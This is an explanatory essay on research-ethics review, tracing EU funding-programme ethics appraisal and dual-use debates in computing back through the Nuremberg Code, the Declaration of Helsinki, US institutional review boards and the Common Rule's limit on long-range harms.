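# Ethics review in EU-funded research: from the Nuremberg Code and the Declaration of Helsinki to computing and AI

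## What research-ethics review is, and how the EU funds research

In research-ethics review, people who have no part in a planned study examine it and decide whether the researchers may do what they propose to the people, animals or environment involved. The practice grew out of medicine. Its two founding texts are the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which came from the trial of Nazi doctors, and the Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association adopted in 1964. Universities and funders have since extended review to psychology, social science and computing. The European Union runs its own review of the research it funds, and a project that fails gets no EU money.

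### What a review decides, and who does the deciding

Reviewers focus mostly on human-subjects research, meaning research that intervenes on, interacts with or uses identifiable data about living people. They check for informed consent, which is a person's free decision to take part after hearing what the study involves and risks. *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021), a guide for applicants by the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, says participants must get an information sheet in terms they can fully understand and may withdraw at any time without consequences. Applicants must also state how participants could be harmed (including psychologically, legally and economically), how likely that is and what they will do about it.

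Erasmus University Rotterdam gives its researchers a longer list of the principles behind EU review, which includes dignity, privacy, the protection of vulnerable people, and respect for the environment and future generations. Most of these are duties to people whom researchers will meet or whose data they will hold, but future generations cannot be asked for consent.

The deciding body is usually a research ethics committee, an independent group that must approve certain studies before they begin. In the United States it is called an institutional review board (IRB). Committees can belong to different institutions, and the University of Ljubljana (2026) directs its staff to faculty, university and hospital committees, and to a separate one for animal experiments. According to *Research ethics in Horizon Europe*, a staff page at the Technical University of Denmark, Danish committees concentrate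 on health research, and the university handles AI and data management under its rules on good scientific conduct and data protection. A Danish computer scientist may well, therefore, face ethics review for the first time when applying for EU funding.

The EU's reviewers are outside ethics experts who advise the Commission, and their work adds to that of local committees rather than replacing it. *Regulation (EU) 2021/695* (2021), the law that set up the current funding programme, still requires researchers to obtain every approval that national or local bodies require before the relevant activity starts. The EU's whole procedure, from the applicant's self-assessment to checks while the project runs, is called the ethics appraisal. The ethics review is the part of it that outside experts carry out before anyone signs a grant.

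### How it differs from scientific review and from law

Under the same regulation, scientific reviewers judge a proposal's excellence, its likely impact and the quality of its plan, although for the European Research Council's frontier grants they judge excellence alone. Ethics experts judge whether the project is ethically acceptable. The University of Zurich's *Ethics Assessment in Horizon Europe* (2025) describes ethics review as a separate process that follows scientific evaluation and covers only the proposals selected there, so a scientifically excellent project can still fail on ethics. The two roles sometimes overlap. When a team wants to use human embryonic stem cells, for example, the scientific experts judge whether the research needs them, and that judgement has moral weight.

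Reviewers check whether research obeys the law, especially on data protection, but the European Commission lists "highest ethical standards" and applicable law as separate obligations. For example, a team that plans a study in a country with looser rules must confirm that an EU member state would have allowed the same activities, so complying with local law is not enough. Similarly, applicants who plan to deceive participants in a psychology experiment need a strong justification, and they must debrief the participants and seek their consent afterwards.

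EU law also bars funding for reproductive cloning of humans, heritable changes to the human genome and the creation of embryos purely for research, and reviewers cannot approve such work however good the safeguards. The Commission must reject or terminate any other project that it finds ethically unacceptable, but the sanction is only financial. The decision does not make the research a crime, and the team may look for another funder.

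### Three kinds of harm

Computing research can hurt people in three different ways. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023), a paper about natural language processing (the branch of computing that deals with human language), contains an example of each.

Some harm falls on people taking part in a study. An online mental-health company used ChatGPT to answer people who asked it for advice, which raised concerns about informed consent and the effect on vulnerable users. If a university had run this as a trial, those people would have been its participants, and an ethics committee would have known to ask whether they had been told about ChatGPT and could refuse.

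Other harm falls on people affected by the finished product. Machine translation systems reproduce gender stereotypes from their training text, so a doctor of unstated sex may become "he" and a nurse "she". Nobody intended this, and even a perfect consent procedure would not have prevented it, because the people affected never took part in an experiment. Reviewers can still partly address the problem at the design stage by asking what data the team will use and how it will test for bias.

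Research can also cause harm when people outside the project later decide to misuse its results. Kaffee and colleagues surveyed language-technology professionals and got 48 complete responses. When asked how someone could use their own work to cause harm, respondents often named disinformation and other deliberate manipulation. For example, a team may build a text generator to help people write, and someone else may use it to spread large numbers of false stories during an election.

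One project can raise all of these. In a trial of a counselling chatbot, for example, volunteers may get bad advice. Later users may get worse advice in Maltese than in English, and a fraudster may copy the system because it is good at gaining people's trust. A reviewer can learn a lot about the volunteers from the recruitment plan and consent form, but almost nothing about how a fraudster might use the system.

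### Dual use and misuse

Research that can serve a second, less welcome purpose is commonly called "dual use". The term has several meanings, and using them interchangeably causes much confusion.

Traditionally, "dual use" means having both civil and military uses. The European Commission's *White Paper on options for enhancing support for research and development* (2024) applies the term to software and technology that could serve both purposes. *Conceptualizing dual use* (Hähnel, 2024) gives the example of a pattern-recognition algorithm that could identify military targets or, after adaptation, cancer cells. In this sense, the term does not imply that the military purpose is wrong.

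Governments' attitudes to dual use have changed. Drawing on earlier historical work, Ulnicane (2020), in *The governance of dual-use research in the EU*, describes how governments saw it as a problem during the Cold War, because a country could obtain military technology under the guise of buying civilian goods. Afterwards they began to promote it, because one research budget could serve both defence and industry. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) credits the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment in the 1990s, which is hard to reconcile with Ulnicane's account, where at least the idea was already present during the Cold War.

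Export-control law defines dual use more narrowly. *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021) reproduces the legal definition, under which dual-use items are goods, software and technology that can serve both civil and military purposes, including anything that could help to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them. An official list names the controlled items, and authorities can extend controls to unlisted ones in certain conditions. According to an annex to the European Commission white paper, the controls are meant to prevent military misuse of civil technology that would undermine peace, and the use of such technology in repression or serious human-rights violations.

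This sense surprises researchers because "export" covers more than shipping physical goods. It includes e-mailing controlled software to a colleague outside the EU and describing controlled technology over the telephone. The controls do not cover basic scientific research or software already in the public domain, meaning software that anyone may pass on without restriction. Export control therefore does little to prevent the reuse of openly published code.

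In its broadest sense, dual use is the potential of research to serve both beneficial and harmful purposes, whether or not they are military. WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) uses this sense for life-science research. Kaffee and colleagues adapt it to computing, defining dual use as the malicious reuse of research products developed without harmful intent. Their definition excludes biased translation, because the harm is unintended, and tools whose main purpose is already harmful.

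Others in the same field define dual use differently. *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (2025) adopts an older definition by the researchers Hovy and Spruit, in which dual use means the unintended consequences of research, and calls it the broader of the two. Kaffee and colleagues object that this older definition leaves out malicious reuse altogether. So specialists in one branch of computing disagree about whether biased translation is a dual-use problem, and even about which definition is broader. People working on advanced AI also had not agreed on a standard definition of a dual-use capability when *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) appeared.

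Hähnel compares four definitions and finds the legal one the most precise, but objects that it identifies only which items count, not what they have in common. The objection is fair, though customs officers can work with a list and would struggle to apply a theory of good and bad purposes.

The EU's forms use the word "misuse". *Potential misuse of research* (2021), a European Commission guidance note for applicants, applies it to any unethical or malevolent use of a project's materials, methods, technologies or knowledge. One of its examples is a study of weak points in airport security, which could make airports safer or help someone plan an attack. Misuse differs from dual use in the civil and military sense because calling something misuse always involves judging it to be wrong. An army's use of an image-recognition tool is military, but people can disagree about whether it is also misuse.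 A police force that uses the same tool to intimidate a minority has misused it, even though there is no military connection.

Misuse is much closer to malicious reuse, but somewhat wider. It includes uses that are unethical but not malicious, and in another of the Commission's examples, a laboratory that reconstitutes an extinct virus, the danger includes accidental release. It does not cover research misconduct such as plagiarism or invented data. Applicants must flag concerns about crime, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction for the EU's separate security review, while ethics experts handle other kinds of misuse.

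### The framework programmes

The EU pays for research mainly through framework programmes, multi-year funds with their own budgets and rules:

- FP1 to FP6: 1984 to 2006.
- FP7: 2007 to 2013.
- Horizon 2020, the eighth: 2014 to 2020.
- Horizon Europe, the ninth and current one: 2021 to 2027.
- FP10, the next: proposed for 2028 to 2034. The draft law, which the university association CESAER (2026) reproduces with its own amendments, keeps the name Horizon Europe.

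The European Commission runs the EU's research funding programmes, partly through other funding bodies. EUbusiness' *Horizon Europe* (2026) puts the current programme's budget at €95.5 billion. The core sum in the regulation is €86.1 billion, and the EU has added to it, with some of the extra money coming from its COVID-19 recovery fund. The programme funds basic science, joint projects on themes such as health, energy and digital technology, and young companies.

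Projects must focus exclusively on civil applications. The European Commission's *Research with an exclusive focus on civil applications* (2021) ties this civil-only rule to intention, so the programme cannot fund research intended for military applications. The rule now has an exception. *Starting this month, the EU innovation agency can support dual-use and defence* (Science|Business, 2026) reported that the European Innovation Council, the part of the programme that backs start-ups, could fund defence technology from June 2026.

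A grant begins with a call for proposals. The typical applicant is a consortium of at least three independent organisations from three different countries, including an EU member state, although a single institution can apply for some grants. Applicants submit a scientific plan and an ethics self-assessment. The self-assessment includes the ethics issues table, a yes-or-no form about matters such as human participants, personal data and AI. Independent experts then evaluate the proposals and rank those that pass the thresholds.

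Ethics experts then review the proposals on the main and reserve lists, before the grant agreement is signed, according to the slides *Ethics Appraisal Procedure* (Fernandez-Ranada, 2026). They may clear a project, clear it on conditions or find it unacceptable. The European Union allows eight months from the proposal deadline to the signing of a grant, or longer if a project needs a full ethics assessment or a security check. The self-assessment becomes part of the signed agreement, so applicants must do what they promised in it, and they can lose some or all of the grant if they don't.

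### Harm outside the experiment

Ethics review takes place before the research begins, so the experts who clear a project have only a plan to assess. Yet the regulation requires applicants to identify foreseeable ethics issues in the "likely impact" of their work as well as in its conduct. The European Commission also wants them to consider risks that will outlast the project.

Kaffee and colleagues argue that current ethics review focuses on what research does to individual subjects and pays too little attention to what it does to society. The bioethicist Williams-Jones (2026), in *When Intent Isn't Enough*, says that asking what the researchers were trying to do is not enough, because harm can arise as research circulates and other people repurpose it. A committee that can send back a bad consent form has no way to question whoever downloads a project's software three years later. The EU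 is now using rules made to protect people inside an experiment to catch harm that arises outside it and afterwards, and it is far from obvious that these rules can do so.

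## The Nuremberg Code of 1947

### German rules before the war

Germany had rules on human experiments long before the Nazis came to power. In the 1890s Albert Neisser, a dermatologist in Breslau, injected young women with a syphilis serum without their knowledge or consent. After a fierce public debate, the Prussian government issued a directive in December 1900. Except for diagnosis, treatment and immunisation, it prohibited medical interventions on minors, on people without full legal capacity and on anyone who had not clearly agreed after hearing about the possible harm. In *Bar jeder Moral*, Eckart (2013) calls this probably the first attempt in any country to regulate the rights of research subjects, but adds that few researchers complied.

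The next scandal came in 1930, when doctors in Lübeck gave a tuberculosis vaccine to 250 children and 72 of them died. Julius Moses, a doctor and Social Democratic member of parliament, pressed for action. In February 1931 the interior minister sent guidelines to every doctor in Germany.

The 14 sections, which appear in English as *German Guidelines on Human Experimentation*, distinguish "innovative therapy", which a doctor tries to help a particular patient, from "scientific experimentation", which has no therapeutic purpose for the person involved. Doctors needed consent for both, but could give innovative therapy without it in an emergency. They could not experiment on dying people at all, or on anyone under 18 if doing so put them in any danger.

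These guidelines stayed formally in force under the Nazis. Eckart blames their failure on abstract wording and on the lack of any body to check what researchers did. *Ausblick*, the closing chapter of a German study of experiments in the Weimar Republic, gives them a little more credit. Jungmann, a contemporary critic of such experiments, recorded a sharp fall in dubious ones after 1931, though abuses continued. In 1932, for example, Edmund Randerath reported injecting dying patients with the contrast agent Thorotrast, and no doctors protested.

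After 1933 the critics fell silent. Moses had to give up his journal and died in the Theresienstadt camp in 1942. *Ausblick* argues that deliberately fatal experiments became possible only once the rule of law had gone, and that a free press and personal liberty would probably have prevented them. This explains the concentration camp experiments better than Eckart's explanation does, because any review body would have answered to the same state that supplied the prisoners, though Eckart's fits cases like Randerath's better.

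### The doctors' trial

On 9 December 1946 an American military tribunal in Nuremberg began to try 20 doctors and three officials. Prosecutors charged them with war crimes, crimes against humanity and conspiracy to commit both, and charged some of them with membership of the SS. The judges later dismissed the conspiracy charge.

Most of the evidence concerned experiments on camp prisoners. At Dachau, doctors exposed prisoners to thin air and extreme cold to learn how to save German airmen, and in some altitude experiments they intended the prisoner to die. At Buchenwald, they infected prisoners with typhus to test vaccines. Marrus, in *The Nuremberg Doctors' Trial in Historical Context*, estimates that all the experiments had several thousand victims at most, but Weindling (2015), in *The Nuremberg Trials and Their Legacy for the Rights of Patients*, reports evidence of at least 15,500. Marrus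 also objects that the focus on experiments distracted from larger medical crimes, such as the forced sterilisation of about 400,000 people.

Defence lawyers argued that the state had ordered the experiments and that its good came before the individual's. They also argued that no international rule separated legal experiments from illegal ones, and that the Allies had carried out similar experiments. American researchers had infected prisoners with malaria.

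The prosecution's first ethics witness, the German psychiatrist Werner Leibbrand, made matters worse for the prosecution by agreeing that the American research was wrong, because prisoners could not be true volunteers. Shuster (1997) explains in *Fifty Years Later* that prosecutors now had to define when a risky experiment was permissible. They relied on Andrew Ivy, an American physiologist whom the American Medical Association (AMA) had chosen to advise them. Ivy testified that prisoners in a democracy could refuse without fear, and that the AMA's principles matched those of doctors throughout the civilised world. Under cross-examination, he admitted that America had no printed rules before December 1946 and that the AMA had adopted its principles because of the trial. Marrus calls Ivy's picture of American practice "far too rosy", since some wartime researchers had experimented on prisoners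 and mentally ill people with little concern for consent.

The 1931 guidelines would have been a much better answer to the defence, because they were German and older than the crimes. Ivy mentioned them twice in court, but the prosecutor did not pursue the subject. *Nuremburg and Research with Patients*, from the US Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), finds no clear reason for this. ACHRE reported in 1995 on government experiments during the Cold War.

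On 19 August 1947 the Nuremberg judges convicted 16 defendants and sentenced seven of them to death. Before giving the individual verdicts, they listed ten conditions for "Permissible Medical Experiments" and declared that everyone already agreed on such principles. Moreno (1997), in *Reassessing the Influence of the Nuremberg Code on American Medical Ethics*, asks why the judges needed to write the principles down if everyone already agreed on them, and suggests that the defence had made a deep impression on the judges. According to Weindling, people began to call the list the "Nuremberg Code" only in the 1960s. He also points out that the phrase "informed consent" does not appear in it.

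### Who wrote the ten points

Telford Taylor, the chief prosecutor, believed that Judge Harold Sebring wrote the Code. Others have credited Ivy or Leo Alexander, a Viennese-born psychiatrist in the US Army who also advised the prosecution. In April 1947 Alexander gave prosecutors a memorandum with six conditions for legitimate experiments. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Nuremberg Code* treats this memorandum as the basis of the Code, in which the judges expanded the six conditions to ten.

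The Code's wording favours Ivy over Alexander as its source. ACHRE's *The American Expert, the American Medical Association, and the Nuremburg Medical Trial* compares the Code with a report Ivy wrote in September 1946, and finds that points 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8 follow it almost word for word. Important parts of point 1 also come from it. Alexander's memorandum repeated much of Ivy's report in similar language, so its resemblance to the Code does not show that the ideas began with Alexander. The judges may never have seen Ivy's report, but they heard him recite the rules in court.

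Shuster concludes that authorship of the Code was shared, and credits the judges with strengthening the consent requirement and adding the subject's right to withdraw. *The Nuremberg Code and the Nuremberg Trial* (1996) also argues that the consent principle reflects the work of lawyers, because medical codes at the time of the crimes did not address consent.

Ghooi (2011), in *The Nuremberg Code*, compares the Code with the 1931 guidelines point by point, derives six of its ten points from them, and calls this plagiarism. The ideas overlap, especially on consent and prior animal tests. But according to ACHRE, Ivy saw the German guidelines only after writing the report, so the passages the judges took from Ivy cannot be copies of them. The Code also lacks some of the best parts of the guidelines, including the rules on children and dying patients.

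Weindling looks for the Code's origins further back, among the victims. In March 1945, doctors who had been prisoners in Auschwitz issued a declaration about the use of inmates as experimental animals and called for trials. Weindling's earlier article, *The Origins of Informed Consent* (2001), emphasises the work of Ivy and an inter-Allied scientific commission before the trial began. This history does more to explain why experiments became a matter for a court than who chose the Code's wording.

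### The ten points

Point 1, by far the longest, begins, "The voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential." Subjects must have the legal capacity to consent, be free from force, deceit and pressure, and understand enough to make a sensible decision. Researchers must tell them the experiment's nature, length, purpose and methods, its reasonably foreseeable dangers, and its possible effects on their health or person. Everyone who starts, directs or works on the experiment is personally responsible for the quality of the consent.

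The Code's first point, which requires the subject's voluntary consent, assumes an experiment on competent adults who deal directly with the researcher and might be coerced. Read literally, it rules out all research on babies or unconscious patients, because it does not allow a parent or guardian to consent for them.

Points 2, 3 and 8 deal with scientific justification. An experiment must promise useful results that researchers cannot get in any other way, and must not be "random and unnecessary". It must build on animal experiments and on knowledge of how the disease or other problem develops, so that the expected results justify doing it. Only qualified scientists may carry it out. These points follow the model of laboratory medicine, in which researchers try a procedure on animals before trying it on people, a step that has no equivalent in a sociologist's interviews.

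Four points limit risk:

- Point 4: researchers must avoid all unnecessary physical and mental suffering and injury.
- Point 5: they must not begin if they have reason to expect death or disabling injury, "except, perhaps", where the experimenting doctors are also subjects.
- Point 6: the risk must not exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem.
- Point 7: they must prepare properly and have adequate facilities to protect the subject against even remote possibilities of injury, disability or death.

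These limits suit a physically dangerous experiment under a doctor's control, such as deliberate infection. The odd exception in point 5 comes from Ivy's report, which gave yellow fever research as its example. Ghooi objects that being willing to risk one's own life does not give anyone the right to endanger another person's, and compares the rule to letting a drunken pilot fly because the pilot would die too. The objection is strong, although under point 1 the other subjects would at least have to volunteer.

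Point 9 allows subjects to end the experiment if they reach a physical or mental state in which continuing seems impossible to them. Point 10 requires the scientist in charge to be prepared to end it if there is probable cause to believe that continuing will injure, disable or kill the subject. Both points assume that the experiment can be interrupted, like a session in a low-pressure chamber. Ivy acknowledged in court that a person already infected with malaria could not simply withdraw. Point 9 is also narrower than the modern right to leave a study at any time, because it applies only to subjects who feel unable to continue.

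The experiments the court examined explain many of the Code's gaps. According to ACHRE, none of the defendants was accused of exploiting patients for research, so the court never had to decide what doctors owe to sick people who might benefit from an experimental treatment, a question the 1931 guidelines had addressed. The Code also does not require review by an independent committee. Researchers judge their own plans, and Eckart complains that the Code, like the 1931 guidelines, provided no way to check on them or punish them.

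### Society's benefit and the later use of results

Two of the points concern society as well as the person in the experiment. Point 2 requires results "for the good of society", and point 6 makes the acceptable risk depend on the importance of the problem. Both points include society only as a beneficiary. Volunteers may run more risk when an experiment promises more good, but researchers don't have to weigh that good against the harm that the results might do to other people.

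The Nuremberg Code probably covers only risks to experimental subjects, not harm from later use of the results. Point 1 requires researchers to disclose effects on the subject, point 7 protects "the experimental subject", and the duty to stop in point 10 applies "during the course of the experiment". No point requires researchers to consider who will receive the results or gives them a duty after the experiment ends. A broader reading is possible, because research that mainly helps poisoners can hardly be for the good of society and point 6 does not specify who bears the risk.

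Marrus notes that the judges understood most of the experiments before them, including those with mustard gas, as work for the armed forces. If well-informed volunteers had inhaled harmless doses of a gas and an army had used the measurements to design a weapon, the researchers could still have met every condition in the Code, provided they were willing to argue that the weapon was good for society.

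In February 1953 the US Secretary of Defense, Charles Wilson, approved a policy based on the Code for experiments on defence against atomic, biological and chemical attack. According to Moreno, officials had added a requirement for written consent and a ban on using prisoners of war. These additions gave subjects more protection but did not restrict what the military could do with its findings.

### Legal standing

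The Code is part of the court's judgment, but the judges did not base their verdicts on it. Washington Courts note in an exhibit on the trial that none of the specific findings against the defendants mentioned it. Fifty years later, Shuster found that no country had adopted the whole Code as law and no major medical association had adopted it as its ethical standard.

Another Nuremberg tribunal was more lenient about drug research. Prosecutors accused officials of the chemical company IG Farben of involvement in experiments on camp inmates, and cited company reports that used the German word *Versuch*. The defence claimed that the word meant "test" rather than "experiment", and the judges gave the defendants the benefit of the doubt. Weindling writes that this "effectively reversed" the guidelines from the doctors' trial. That seems too strong, because the judges acquitted the defendants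 over doubts about the evidence and did not rule that researchers could experiment without consent.

The consent principle did enter international law. According to Medical Xpress (2024), it appears in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty that prohibits medical or scientific experiments on people without their free consent. American courts made much less use of the Code. None cited it until 1973, according to Moreno, and by 1997 the Supreme Court had commented on it only in a dissent. The dissent came in a 1987 case in which an Army sergeant had tried to sue the government over illegal drug experiments, but the law did not allow soldiers to sue over injuries connected with their service.

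### Why many doctors thought it did not concern them

By the usual account, American doctors saw the Code as a response to the Nazis and therefore irrelevant to themselves. Moreno quotes Jay Katz's summary of their attitude: "a good code for barbarians but an unnecessary code for ordinary physicians". Doctors saw little resemblance between a concentration camp and a hospital, and they trusted the Hippocratic tradition to keep their own profession ethical. They also knew that an absolute consent rule would end research on children. Medical Xpress adds that some physicians disliked the Code because it came from judges.

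*The Nuremberg Code and the Nuremberg Trial* argues that the judges meant the Code to apply beyond the case before them. The Code's text supports this, since it opens with medical experiments in general and does not mention the concentration camps.

Historians disagree about how much doctors knew. Moreno writes that Americans did not follow the trial closely, though the verdicts made the front page of the *New York Times*, while *Martin Salgo and the Dawn of Patient Autonomy* describes the trial as widely reported. The AMA did little to publicise its own rules, printing them in small type among other business. ACHRE thinks only an exceptionally diligent member would have found them there.

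Some researchers and officials, however, did take notice of the Code. In the early 1950s the sociologist Renée Fox observed doctors on a research ward who were very conscious of their ethical dilemmas, and she paraphrased the Code as the principle behind their use of human subjects. In 1950 Shields Warren, head of biology and medicine at the Atomic Energy Commission, opposed radiation experiments on prisoners because the United States had recently tried Germans for the same thing. The Pentagon's 1953 policy is further evidence that not everyone dismissed the Code, although Moreno concludes that such policies did little to change medical researchers' behaviour.

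The distinction between healthy volunteers and patients explains much of this evidence. ACHRE found that American researchers had a tradition of seeking consent from healthy subjects that went back at least to Walter Reed's experiments around 1900. With patients, they relied on trust in the doctor. The Code therefore required little that was new in research on healthy volunteers, but a great deal in research on patients.

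Events at Harvard Medical School support this reading. In 1961 the school's administrators noticed that the Army had put the Code's principles into its research contracts. Joseph Gardella, an assistant dean, objected that the Code was a response to Nazi atrocities and not necessarily suited to American research. He also doubted that sick people could understand complex information. Henry Beecher, a member of the school's administrative board, drafted an alternative that relied more on the relationship between doctor and patient, and the Army soon let Harvard use it in place of the Code. By then the World Medical Association was working on its own, more flexible rules, which became the Declaration of Helsinki.

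## The Declaration of Helsinki and review by committee, 1964 to 2024

### A guide by doctors for doctors

The World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national medical associations, adopted the *Declaration of Helsinki* in June 1964, seventeen years after the judges at Nuremberg announced their Code. Doctors wrote the Declaration for other doctors. It describes its standards as "only a guide" and states that doctors must still answer to the laws of their own countries.

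The Declaration has separate rules for research that aims to help a patient and for research with no therapeutic value for the person involved. The German guidelines of 1931 made much the same distinction, but the Nuremberg Code did not.

Under the 1964 Declaration, a doctor treating a sick person "must be free" to try a new measure that, in the doctor's judgement, offers hope of saving life, restoring health or relieving suffering. The doctor should explain it fully and obtain consent, but only "if at all possible, consistent with patient psychology". A doctor who believed that a cancer diagnosis would crush a patient could therefore try an experimental drug without asking. The Nuremberg Code had no such exception to consent. The main limit on the doctor was that research combined with treatment had to be justified by its value to the patient.

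The rules for research without therapeutic value were much closer to the Nuremberg Code's. The doctor had to explain the nature, purpose and risk of the research and obtain free consent, normally in writing. Subjects could withdraw at any time, whereas the Code gave that right only to people who felt unable to continue. But a legal guardian could now consent for someone who lacked legal capacity, which made research on young children possible. This was hard to reconcile with another clause, which said that subjects should be able to "exercise fully" their power of choice, since a baby cannot do so. The 1975 revision removed that clause but still allowed guardians to consent.

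Doctors also had to compare a project's risks with its foreseeable benefits "to the subject or to others". Benefits to others had also counted at Nuremberg, but the text mentions risk only to the subject. No one outside the research team had to see the comparison. The doctor decided whether a project was worth its risks, whether a patient could bear to be asked for consent and when to stop the experiment.

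### Beecher, Tuskegee and the first compulsory committees

Such judgement was already failing badly at respected American hospitals. In 1966 Henry Beecher, the Harvard anaesthetist who had helped replace the Nuremberg principles in the school's Army contracts, published "Ethics and Clinical Research" in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The article described 22 studies by prominent institutions in which, as Harvard Magazine quotes it, researchers "risked the health or the life of their subjects" without informed consent, or any consent. Some studies withheld treatment from people with typhoid or rheumatic fever. Others infected mentally disabled children with hepatitis, or injected live cancer cells into people who did not know what they were getting.

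After this, it was much harder to dismiss research ethics as a problem only for Nazis. Beecher valued informed consent but thought a conscientious and compassionate investigator was a more reliable safeguard, even though investigators were the problem in his 22 cases.

The US government chose a different safeguard, independent review before the research began. In the same year the Surgeon General, who headed the Public Health Service, made this review a condition of the Service's grants. The boards that universities and hospitals set up for these reviews became known as institutional review boards (IRBs).

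In a memorandum of December 1966, the Surgeon General addressed social and behavioural research that posed no personal risk. The memorandum, partly reproduced by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, listed the important issues as voluntary participation, confidentiality and protection of the subject from "misuse of the findings". A funder was therefore already worried about misuse that could harm the people studied, such as an employer obtaining a worker's answers to a questionnaire, but not about harm to people outside the study.

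Meanwhile the Public Health Service was running one of the worst studies itself. From 1932 its doctors observed the course of untreated syphilis in several hundred Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama. They did not tell the men they had syphilis, and withheld penicillin long after it became the standard treatment. The study ended in 1972, after a newspaper exposed it. The government appointed the Tuskegee Syphilis Study Ad Hoc Advisory Panel to examine its research policies, and the panel's *Final Report on Charge III* concluded that the study "was not an isolated phenomenon".

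The study also harmed some of the men's relatives. From 1975 the government made reparations to 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught syphilis as a result, according to SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022). SACHRP is a committee that advises the US health secretary on research ethics. None of these relatives were subjects of the study, so even a perfect consent procedure for subjects would not have covered them.

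In 1974 Congress passed the National Research Act, which required IRB review of all human-subjects research funded by the health department. A National Commission then began work on the principles that boards should apply.

### Committees enter the Declaration

The WMA adopted review by committee the following year, at its assembly in Tokyo. Its *Declaration of Helsinki* (1975) requires researchers to describe each experiment in a written protocol and send it to an independent committee for "consideration, comment and guidance", but does not require the committee's approval. American boards had more power, because researchers could lose their grant if a board refused approval. The Declaration gave doctors everywhere a professional standard that included outside review, and funders, eventually including the EU, made review a condition of their grants.

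The committee also gained some control over the exception for patients. In 1964, a doctor could decide privately not to obtain informed consent. Now a doctor who considered it essential not to obtain consent had to give the specific reasons in the protocol, which the committee would read.

Several other changes strengthened the subject's position. Researchers had to explain their aims and methods, expected benefits, and possible hazards and discomfort. If a patient depended on the researcher, an independent doctor should ask for consent. Journals should refuse reports of experiments that broke the rules, a sanction that neither the Code nor the 1964 text had provided.

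The revision also put the subject's interests above those of "science and society". This rule prevents researchers from sacrificing a volunteer for the general good, but it does not address research that is safe for the volunteer and risky for society. For example, an experiment on which false rumours spread fastest might do its willing participants no harm, but a propagandist could later use the findings. The revision's only new provisions for anything other than human subjects called for "special caution" in research that might affect the environment and respect for the welfare of laboratory animals.

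### The American limit on long-range effects

The National Commission published its best-known work, the *Belmont Report*, in 1979. The report's principles are respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and limiting harm) and justice in who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it. The AAUP, an association of American university professors, notes that the report derives informed consent from respect for persons. Most of the Commission's reports made detailed recommendations for administrators, but the Commission asked the health department to adopt the whole *Belmont Report* as its policy, so that officials, boards and scientists would refer to the same principles.

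The Commission recognised that research could affect subjects' families and "society at large", but expected risks and benefits to the immediate subject to carry special weight. SACHRP suggests that the mention of families may refer to what happened at Tuskegee.

The health department revised its regulations in 1981, and in 1991 sixteen federal agencies adopted their core as a shared policy, the Common Rule. With a few exceptions, the federal government funds research on human subjects only if an IRB approves it. The National Academies' *Tracing Changes in Regulatory Language* shows that the definition of a human subject did not change between 1981 and 1991. That definition does not cover people harmed years later by a study's results, and some computing studies also fall outside it.

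Under the Common Rule, IRBs also should not count among a study's risks any "long-range effects" that might follow when people later use its findings (45 CFR 46.111(a)(2)). The regulation gives effects on public policy as an example.

This instruction goes back to the National Commission's report on IRBs, published in the Federal Register (1978), the US government's official journal. The Commission wanted boards to consider only risks and benefits that might result from the conduct of the research. But it added that long-range effects could be relevant when an institution decided whether to host a project, and that an IRB could advise the institution's leaders in such cases. The regulation keeps the exclusion but leaves out the advisory role, so it gives no one the job of considering long-range effects.

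The Commission said little in defense of the exclusion, but its other comments suggest that it did not want committees set up to protect volunteers to start deciding which knowledge was worth having. It told boards not to block low-risk studies merely because they thought the science was of marginal importance. If the subjects were normal adults, a board's main job was to make sure they were properly informed, unless the risk was extreme.

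SACHRP defends the limit by arguing that long-range harms are speculative and depend on many later events. It also acknowledges a common complaint about "mission creep", in which boards take on so many duties that they neglect the people they are meant to protect. Political bias is another danger, because boards that could reject a study for its likely effect on policy might well reject conclusions they disliked. In a comment on *Taking Seriously the Downstream Risks of Research*, from PRIM&R, an American association for people who work in research ethics, a reader recalled a meeting which made clear that some IRB staff would regard research supporting gun control as harmful.

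AI research has nevertheless led Elisa Hurley, the association's executive director, who wrote the post, to think it may be time to reconsider the limit. Hurley argues that the public pays for much research and supplies its volunteers in the expectation that it will serve the public good, so it is fair to ask researchers to think about how others will use their work. Hurley gives the example of the gunman who killed ten Black people in a Buffalo grocery store and cited genetics research to justify the killings. A committee probably could not have foreseen that crime, but it might have foreseen that racists would be interested in the research.

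Like the Nuremberg Code, the regulation also counts benefits to society but not harms to it. Boards must weigh risks to subjects against benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge. Much of that importance depends on how people later use the knowledge. A board can therefore credit a study for a future cure but must ignore its possible use in a weapon. To correct this, the same commenter proposed treating the importance of some knowledge as negative. This is ingenious, but boards would then be weighing the later harms that the regulation excludes.

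SACHRP itself wants boards to consider some risks to people other than research subjects. For example, people who never joined a vaccine trial may catch an infection from someone who did. SACHRP recommends that boards try to reduce such risks if they are more than minimal. It wants boards to consider how likely, serious and foreseeable the harm is, and how directly it follows from the research (its "causal proximity").

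One of its examples is a study of aggression in the younger brothers of teenage offenders. The study could stigmatise the families of such teenagers, and a board should consider this because the harm follows directly from the research or its publication. The authorities might also use the results to justify keeping those families under surveillance. SACHRP puts this second harm outside the board's responsibility because it depends on later decisions by other people.

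By this test, malicious reuse of research will nearly always be too remote, even when it is easy to foresee. But remoteness is a poor guide to how much a harm matters, and SACHRP concedes that an event can be "highly probable but causally remote". The better argument for the limit is that an IRB knows how to review a consent form but has no particular skill in predicting what governments or criminals will do. That is a good reason to have another body assess the risk of malicious reuse, but not a reason to skip the assessment.

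### The quarrel over placebos

While Americans argued about the scope of review, the Declaration's rule on control groups caused difficulties. The 1975 text entitled every patient in a medical study, including any control group, to the "best proven diagnostic and therapeutic method". Read strictly, this rules out placebos when an effective treatment exists. The 1996 revision added an exception for studies where no proven method existed, and the 2000 revision kept it in different words.

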